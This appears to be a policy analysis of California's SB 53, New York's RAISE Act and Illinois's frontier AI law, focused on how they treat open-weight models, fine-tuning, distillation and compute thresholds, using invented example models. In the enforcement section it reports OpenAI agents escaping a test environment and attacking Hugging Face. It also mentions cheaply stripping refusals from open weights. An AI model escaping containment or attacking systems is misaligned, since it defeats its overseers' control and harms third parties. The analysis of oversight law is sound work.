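|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments and their results in that report | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
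| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | No | Yes |

The basic report contains very little about danger. It gives a contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A smaller company could publish the weights of a very capable model with this report and no risk assessment. The act also has no penalty for a smaller company that skips the report, though the state might try to use another law.

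Large developers have to do much more. Their frameworks must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test models against them, choose safeguards and consider the results before a release. They must also describe how they use outside assessors and secure "unreleased" weights against theft. The word "unreleased" leaves room for open release. The law also protects staff who assess safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations.

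Few companies have all these duties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including Meta, which has published open-weight models. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Counting the computing power

Under SB 53, developers must count the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." to an earlier model.

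The threshold is fairly simple to apply when a company modifies its own model. Suppose a company trains Lapwing, an invented model, with 9.8×10^25 operations. This is just below the threshold of 10^26, so the company does not have to publish a report when it releases the weights. Three months later, it fine-tunes Lapwing on legal documents with another 4×10^24 operations, about 4% of the original run. The total is now 1.02×10^26, so the new version is a frontier model and the company must publish a report when releasing it.

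It is much less clear whether an outsider who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Curlew, the invented open-weight model used to illustrate SB 1047, took 2×10^26 operations to train. A hotel chain downloads it and spends about $10,000 fine-tuning it to answer guests' questions, using 10^22 operations. The hotel chain's copy is still a frontier model because its training included Curlew's original run.

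In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) wrote that the statute seemed to include the base model's computing power. Curl gave the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, although it is nowhere near the frontier of AI research.

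The definition of a frontier developer suggests otherwise. It refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and the hotel chain used one twenty-thousandth of Curlew's total. Counting only the outsider's own computing power is probably the better interpretation, and it fits the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Still, "the developer" could mean whoever makes the latest change, and legislators told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

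The choice of interpretation matters in some cases and not in others:

| Change | Earlier operations | Added operations | Duties if all computing counts | Duties if only the modifier's own counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapwing's developer fine-tunes it | 9.8×10^25 | 4×10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| A hotel chain fine-tunes Curlew | 2×10^26 | 10^22 | Yes | No |
| An outside laboratory fine-tunes Lapwing | 9.8×10^25 | 4×10^24 | Yes | No |
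| A technology company retrains Curlew | 2×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The narrower interpretation leaves a gap. The laboratory's version of Lapwing would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, because neither the laboratory nor Lapwing's original developer has used enough computing power alone. At Curlew's prices, an outsider could spend about $100 million on modifications before having any duties. SB 1047 would have made the outsider responsible at about $30 million and the initial developer responsible below that.

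Curl too worried that this gap could let companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes legal software, fine-tune open-weight models and offer abilities near the frontier with little oversight. Curl suggested counting all the computing power but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI business. That would exclude Airbnb and the hotel chain, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means.

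It would not solve another problem that Curl raised, which is that developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used. Alibaba had not done so for Qwen. A company building on such a model can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold, and a regulator can't easily check.

California may yet clarify the rule. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the definitions every year and send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. It must consider the views of the open-source community, whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It stopped taking public input at the start of June 2026. The department can only recommend changes, so changing the definitions would take a new law.

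### Whether risk assessments must include modified copies

Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can send the weights to a red team without first publishing a report.

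The Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. People have been removing refusals from open models for under $200 since 2023, so a developer that releases a model for others to modify can easily foresee harm from a copy without refusals. The same argument applies to harm from a copy used with a scaffold or a set of tools that attackers already use.

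The definition of catastrophic risk also has several exclusions, and none covers fine-tuning by others. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that a risk falls outside the definition just because someone else modified the model.

The definition supports including modified copies, but the duty to assess them is weaker because it leaves the method to the developer. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" setting thresholds and assessing whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to fine-tune the model, give it tools or use any other particular method. SB 1047 would have explicitly required developers to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications. SB 53 has no similar explicit requirement, which makes it harder to infer one.

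Suppose Curlew's developer asks the model 100 questions about weapons, and it refuses to answer 98. The developer tests nothing else and reports that the risk is low. If its framework promised only to test models as released, the developer has probably met its duty to publish and follow a framework. If the framework promised to test a version without refusals, the developer has broken the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Companies that promise more therefore take on more legal risk, which gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

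The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat. If the developer knew that its engineers could remove Curlew's refusals in an afternoon, a report that mentioned only the refusals could well be misleading. The act protects statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never tried to remove the refusals might have acted in good faith, but by 2026 relying on refusals alone to assess open weights would be hard to call reasonable.

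Federal guidance could also strengthen the framework, because developers must explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practice. NIST's second draft on misuse risk recommends fine-tuning as one way to learn what a model can do. However, NIST hasn't finished the draft, and a company could explain that it considered it and chose another method.

A framework's commitments can also change at short notice. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The developer could arguably drop a promise to test fine-tuned copies on 1 March, publish a model's weights on 5 March and wait until the end of the month to publish the change. The state might reply that the old framework still applied until then, but this isn't explicit in the act. Public criticism at that point could still lead a company to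 withdraw a closed model, but people could already have copied open weights many times.

Even if a developer doesn't change its framework, it can publish the report on a new model at the same time as the weights, which leaves the public no time to react before the release.

### Substantially modified versions

A frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The act doesn't define "substantially", but large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* therefore advises companies to write their own definition, covering fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. Smaller frontier developers must make the same judgement but don't have to publish how they make it.

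A company could treat a version as substantially modified if it used, say, 5% more computing power than the last one. Removing a model's refusals would never take that much, although it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes. A rule based on tested abilities would work better, as long as the developer compares the two versions without refusals and with the same tools. Otherwise, a new version could look more capable only because it refuses fewer questions.

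GLM-5.3 is a good test case because further training alone made it much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. Any sensible definition would require a new report for a change that large, but SB 53 would require one only if the model passed the computing threshold and the company making the change was a frontier developer.

Open weights make the second condition important. If the hotel chain publishes its version of Curlew, Curlew's developer doesn't have to produce a report, because it isn't the one deploying the modified version. The hotel chain doesn't have to produce one either, unless Curlew's original training run counts as its own. The same applies to an amateur who publishes a copy of Curlew with its refusals removed.

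A company that has trained its own frontier model may be an exception. The duty applies to a frontier developer that deploys a modified version of "an existing frontier model", which doesn't have to be its own. If such a company fine-tunes Curlew and offers the result to customers, it might have to publish a report on that version, even if the fine-tuning cost only $10,000. The hotel chain could offer an identical model without publishing a report. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but it follows from the wording.

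### Which harms count, and against what baseline

A mass-casualty incident counts as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

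The condition on human oversight excludes much of what a downstream modifier might do with open weights. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes Curlew on hacking, has it write an exploit and directs each step of an attack that causes $2 billion of damage. That attack has meaningful human oversight, so it isn't a catastrophic risk under this part of the law. If the same criminal puts Curlew in a scaffold and leaves it to attack alone, it probably is. A developer that tests only whether a model can answer questions about hacking would miss the autonomous attacks that the law covers, but testing for those attacks alone could overlook the help a model gives human hackers.

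The Legislature also excluded risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion sets a kind of baseline that differs from the one in much federal guidance. NTIA and NIST both include existing AI models in the baseline, but under SB 53, information doesn't count as public just because another foundation model provides it.

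In the earlier laboratory-planning example, the success rate with the new model is 20 points higher than with web search but only 2 points higher than with an older open-weight model, so NTIA's framework would give little reason to restrict the new model. The older model is irrelevant to SB 53's exclusion. If the new model provides crucial instructions that people can otherwise get only from the older one, the risk from those instructions still counts, so the relevant comparison is closer to the one with web search.

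This largely avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release. SB 53 also goes further than SB 1047 by excluding foundation models of every size as sources. Under SB 1047, developers could still have treated a small model's answers as public information. But a specialised biology model may be too narrow to count as a foundation model, so its output could still make information "public" under SB 53. A chatbot's answer that someone has posted on a website might do the same, which was also a problem with SB 1047.

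The exclusion compares the information a model provides with what was already available, rather than comparing people's success rates. Like SB 1047's version, it probably doesn't cover a model that combines obscure public facts, since the combined explanation wasn't available in a "substantially similar form". It also doesn't cover a model that operates laboratory equipment or attacks a computer by itself.

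Existing models could still matter because a catastrophic risk exists only if the developer's conduct would "materially contribute" to the harm. A company could argue that publishing its weights contributes little when attackers can already download an equally capable model. OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss when it pointed to Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SB 53 neither endorses this argument nor rules it out. One objection is that an attacker who used Curlew still got help from it, even if another model could have helped as much.

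SB 53 also keeps SB 1047's exclusion for harm that involves other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If an attacker's program finds the flaw, breaks in and steals the data, and Curlew only writes a summary afterwards, Curlew's developer doesn't have to count that risk. If Curlew chooses the targets and directs the program, the harm counts even though Curlew couldn't have broken in alone. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to test the model with tools and compare the results with what the tools achieve alone.

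### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate before training begins how much computing power it will use, and small firms don't have to pay to test their models just to find out whether the law applies. But the threshold works well only if dangerous models generally need more computing power than safe ones.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and considered training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

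The total apparently includes training after the base model was finished, so it is comparable to SB 53's count. Anthropic may still be subject to the law. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more, and a single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. The law would then require its framework and reports to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on many of its models anyway, but a more secretive company could release an equally capable model below the threshold and publish nothing.

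This is a serious weakness in the law's coverage of open weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to eight months. If Anthropic can build leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, other companies will probably be able to publish similarly capable weights without crossing the threshold. SB 53 would then not require a risk assessment of the published model, let alone of modified copies.

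Kaplan's figures also show how much a model can improve after its basic training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically on a measure of how well the base model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 by the same kind of measure, but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, since the companies use different data and the tests had different settings. They suggest that similar base models can differ considerably after further training, which downstream modifiers can do on any open-weight model.

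Anthropic described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some of the more capable models. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

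Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, would bring in more open-weight models, including Lapwing from its first release. It is unclear whether the compute from the original training run counts toward the total for outsiders who fine-tune a model. If it does, the lower threshold would also cover many more businesses like the hotel chain, so California should settle that question first.

No compute threshold handles distillation well. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl noted that the student can rival the teacher while using far less computing power. A company could keep a large teacher private and publish only the student's weights. Adding the teacher's computing power to the student's total would close this gap, but regulators would need to know which teacher the company had used and how much computing power its training had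 used.

Small specialised models are another gap in the act's coverage. The Legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this could require more legislation, but it chose to start with the largest models. That was defensible in 2025, when many people assumed that the most capable models would all be trained with well over 10^26 operations, but Kaplan's disclosure makes it much harder to defend now.

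### Frameworks and enforcement so far

There is little evidence yet that SB 53 has led developers of open-weight models to promise tests of fine-tuned copies. One such developer, Nvidia, had a framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), before the law took effect. The framework states that Nvidia had no frontier models under development as of August 2025 but could apply its existing methods to new capabilities as they emerged. Nvidia used "frontier" in its own sense, and its statement doesn't settle whether a later model would exceed California's threshold.

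OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, a voluntary test done before SB 53 existed, remains the clearest precedent for a promise to test modified versions of an open-weight model. In a useful framework for open weights, the developer would commit to running such tests on an ongoing basis and specify how much fine-tuning the testers will do, which tools they will add and which results would stop the release. California could then enforce that commitment.

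Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Open-weight licences usually permit modification, so harm from a modified copy might not qualify. Catastrophic harm would qualify separately, but the developer may never find out which model an attacker used. Damage of $900 million from a modified copy, with no injuries, would also fall below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

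The first big test of the reporting rules involved closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the 10^26-operation limit for leaving the incident unregulated. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

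California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. The alleged conduct closely resembles conduct that SB 53 prohibits for large developers.

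The older laws may be more useful to the state. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows much larger penalties per violation, but its penalty section doesn't provide for court orders or the recovery of profits.

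California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Outsiders can't see how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, though it doesn't have to say how many incidents involved open weights.

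## New York's RAISE Act and other state laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill would have required large developers to test how modification could make a model more dangerous, which SB 53 does not explicitly require. In 2026 legislators replaced the bill with a text based largely on SB 53 and dropped the testing requirement.

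### Two texts under one name

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. The law firm A&O Shearman reported that she signed the bill as passed, after lawmakers agreed to amend it the following January. Her approval memorandum described the negotiated version, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Summaries of the RAISE Act from that winter may therefore describe either version.

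The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and put a new one in its place. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
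| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Tests for modification, extra computing and added software | Required | Not mentioned |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded if a source other than a foundation model provides it |
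| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The original 90 days ended on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. On a literal reading, the stricter text was in force for about a week, but this probably had no practical effect.

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that Hochul said the changes were meant to bring New York's law closer to California's SB 53. Matching rules make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but that doesn't show that testing modified copies was impractical or unnecessary.

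### The lost testing duty

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to have a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain criminal conduct by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention.

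The tests also had to examine whether the model could "be modified, be executed with increased computational resources" or "be combined with other software" in a way that would increase the risk. They had to cover misuse, loss of control and use of the model to create another frontier model as well.

The developer had to describe its tests in a protocol and implement that protocol, so it could not skip a test it had described. It also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. For an open-weight model, outsiders could have repeated it on the actual weights.

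The wording suits open-weight models well because it covers fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds. It is also unusually clear about computing power at run time. A developer that gave its model only one attempt at each task would have had trouble arguing that it had tested the effect of extra computing power.

But legislators did not specify a fine-tuning budget, a number of attempts or a period for forecasting new tools. They also listed the changes as alternatives, so a developer might have tested each one separately. If Curlew, the invented open-weight model from the California examples, completes 10 of 100 tasks as released, 18 after fine-tuning and 20 with a good scaffold, it might complete 45 with both, and separate tests would miss this most dangerous version.

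The bill was also vague about the baseline for judging risk. A modified model would naturally be compared with the original. The test for release was whether the risk was "unreasonable", but legislators did not specify whether to compare it with the risk from web search, closed models or other open-weight models.

The amendment removed all of the testing language. A large frontier developer must now describe "in detail" how it "handles" matters such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them. This is slightly firmer than SB 53, which uses "approaches" instead of "handles". However, a developer can still write a detailed account of tests that include no fine-tuning or tools.

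The amendment also narrowed incident reporting. Under the original text, developers had 72 hours to report any critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify a frontier model" that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. If someone had found an inexpensive way around Curlew's fine-tuning-resistant training, its developer might have had to tell the state before anyone was hurt. Now, unauthorised modification of a model's weights is reportable in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. The change is a loss for open weights, because early reports of broken safeguards would help other developers decide whether to rely on the same methods.

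### Models trained on another model's output

The original act also covered knowledge distillation. A student model counted as a frontier model if its teacher had crossed the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and if the computing for the student had cost more than $5 million.

This would have closed a gap that remains in SB 53. Suppose Curlew's developer had kept Curlew private, spent $8 million training a small model on Curlew's answers, and published only the small model's weights. The developer would have had to test the small model for dangerous modifications before release, even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

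The rule was less effective for outsiders, because a company became a large developer only if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up whose only project was an $8 million model distilled from Curlew would have made a frontier model but had none of the duties.

A fine-tuned copy of Curlew would not normally have counted as a distilled model, because training Curlew on chemistry papers, for example, involves no larger teacher model and leaves its size unchanged. The copy might still have counted as a frontier model because of Curlew's first training run. But the hobbyist or hotel chain that made it would not have been a large developer, so the main duties would have stayed with Curlew's developer at the time of the original release.

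Someone could also fine-tune a small open-weight model on Curlew's answers. That could count as distillation, but few such projects would cost more than $5 million. Three other limits would have mattered for more expensive ones:

- The student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. A small model that matched Curlew in virology and was poor at everything else might not have qualified.
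- The definition covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output. A company that used Curlew to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was different.
- The teacher had to qualify through its own training. A student of a student was therefore outside the rule, even if little capability was lost along the way.

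Legislators dropped the distillation rule in 2026. The new text adds up the computing power used for a model's original training and later modifications. A student model trained from scratch is not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's computing power probably doesn't count toward the student's total.

### When another person causes the harm

The original act had a specific rule for harm caused by someone other than the developer. Harm by an "intervening human actor" did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all three of these conditions held:

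1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Suppose an attacker downloads Curlew, trains away its refusals, fine-tunes it on chemistry and uses its instructions to make a weapon that kills 120 people. If the attacker could not have made the weapon without those instructions, publishing Curlew was very likely a substantial factor in the deaths. The developer might argue that another open model would have helped just as much, but courts have traditionally used the substantial-factor test partly for cases in which either of two causes would have been enough, which weakens that argument.

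Foreseeability is harder to assess. Somebody will almost certainly remove the refusals of a popular open model, but this condition concerns the attack itself. Suppose 200,000 people download Curlew and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a mass killing with it. The chance that at least one tries is about 18%. Most people would find that alarming, but it is hard to call the attack "probable". With a million downloads, the chance rises to 63%, so the same model could pass or fail this condition depending on how many people download it.

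The last condition depends on whether keeping the weights private counts as a "safety protocol" or an "alternative design". If it does, a developer could nearly always have prevented the harm by offering Curlew only through an API. If it doesn't, the developer could argue that no safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so no reasonable measure would have prevented the harm. That would be perverse, because the defence for publishing open weights would get stronger as the available protections got weaker. The first reading seems better, since a protocol was supposed to contain "reasonable protections and procedures" for reducing the risk, and a staged release is such a procedure.

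The ban on release and the testing duty, which applied before any attack took place, both referred to critical harm, so harm that failed any of the three conditions arguably fell outside them too. The original act therefore required more testing than SB 53 but may have covered less of the misuse that open weights make possible.

A 2026 amendment removed the three conditions. New York now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's conduct will materially contribute to the harm. An 18% chance of an attack could easily meet that definition without being probable. On this point the amended definition is probably broader than the one it replaced, although the duties attached to it are much weaker. Legislators kept the developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a particular harm.

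### What applies from January 2027

According to a note in the codified version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the article takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 developers do not yet have to publish frameworks or reports under it.

From that date, New York's duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on new or substantially modified models will be much the same as California's. Publishing weights counts as deployment in both states.

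The computing rule also follows California's, so it is equally unclear whether a hotel chain that fine-tunes Curlew becomes a frontier developer. The exclusions for public information and for harm involving other software are the same.

New York differs more in how it will supervise companies. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January with DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

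DIGIT can make rules, including additional requirements to report or publish safety information. It could require large developers to disclose how much fine-tuning they did in their tests, which tools they added and how many attempts they allowed. That would restore some of what the amendment removed, since a company that had tested only the released version would have to say so. DIGIT probably could not order the tests themselves, because the act does not explicitly give it that power.

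The state may also run some of its own tests. According to the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a new centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The plan is to bring together more than 80 researchers and give them access to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. If a model's weights are open, such a centre could fine-tune a copy without asking the developer.

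Under the amended act, New York could not stop a release even after a worrying result. 張 also reported that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the New York City Council in October and could not promise to automatically hold back models that had not passed independent safety tests.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-model law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier*, a late October 2026 review of these laws by the think tank AEI, covers the same three states, California, New York and Illinois.

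According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in the other two acts. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same rules on counting fine-tuning, harm involving other software, and information from sources other than foundation models. It does not require testing copies that others might modify.

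Illinois legislators considered specifying who is responsible for modified copies of a model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, the term "frontier developer" would not have covered the company that originally trained a model "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The person who modified the model would have become a frontier developer only if they met the definition themselves.

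The clause was presumably meant to free Curlew's developer from duties concerning other people's versions. Read literally, it could also have ended the company's status as a frontier developer as soon as any hobbyist modified Curlew. The senate passed a version without the clause, which avoids that problem but leaves the division of responsibility unstated.

The Illinois senate's text is also slightly less helpful to small modifiers than the laws in California and New York. Those laws refer to the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. The Illinois text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold, and computing power from the original training run counts toward that threshold. A court could still decide that the hotel chain's $10,000 of fine-tuning isn't enough to make it a frontier developer.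 If the court decided otherwise and the chain had revenue above $500 million, the chain's guest chatbot would oblige it to publish a framework and have an independent audit every year.

Those audits, which start in 2028 along with the framework duty, check whether a company has complied with the law. An auditor could find that Curlew's developer had broken a promise to test fine-tuned copies, but would have little basis for objecting if the developer had never made that promise.

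The text's one provision for models below the threshold encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving other foundation models. This could bring in reports about smaller open-weight models that the rest of the law doesn't cover.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress, but a court could block a law that conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute.

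In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

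Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that progress might be slow.

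Congress had not passed a general law on private AI systems by 4 November, according to 張. No court appears to have struck down any of the three frontier laws. California's duties therefore remain in force, and companies have to prepare for those in New York and Illinois.

If Congress overrode these laws, the immediate loss for open-weight testing would be limited, because none of them explicitly requires a developer to test a fine-tuned copy or add tools. The larger loss would be that states could no longer enforce the promises companies make in their frameworks or penalise misleading statements about risk. New York also could no longer use DIGIT's rules to demand more detail about testing.

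A three-year override of state laws would be long compared with the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. If that lag stays at roughly four to eight months, people could download the equivalent of today's best closed models for at least 28 of the 36 months, and the weights would stay in circulation after state laws applied again.

The Senate proposal could put open-weight models under stricter rules than the three state laws it would displace, none of which lets officials block a release because the model is too dangerous. The proposal's effect would depend on whether officials assessed a model as its developer planned to publish it or after a capable attacker had modified it. Officials would also have to act before the model was published.
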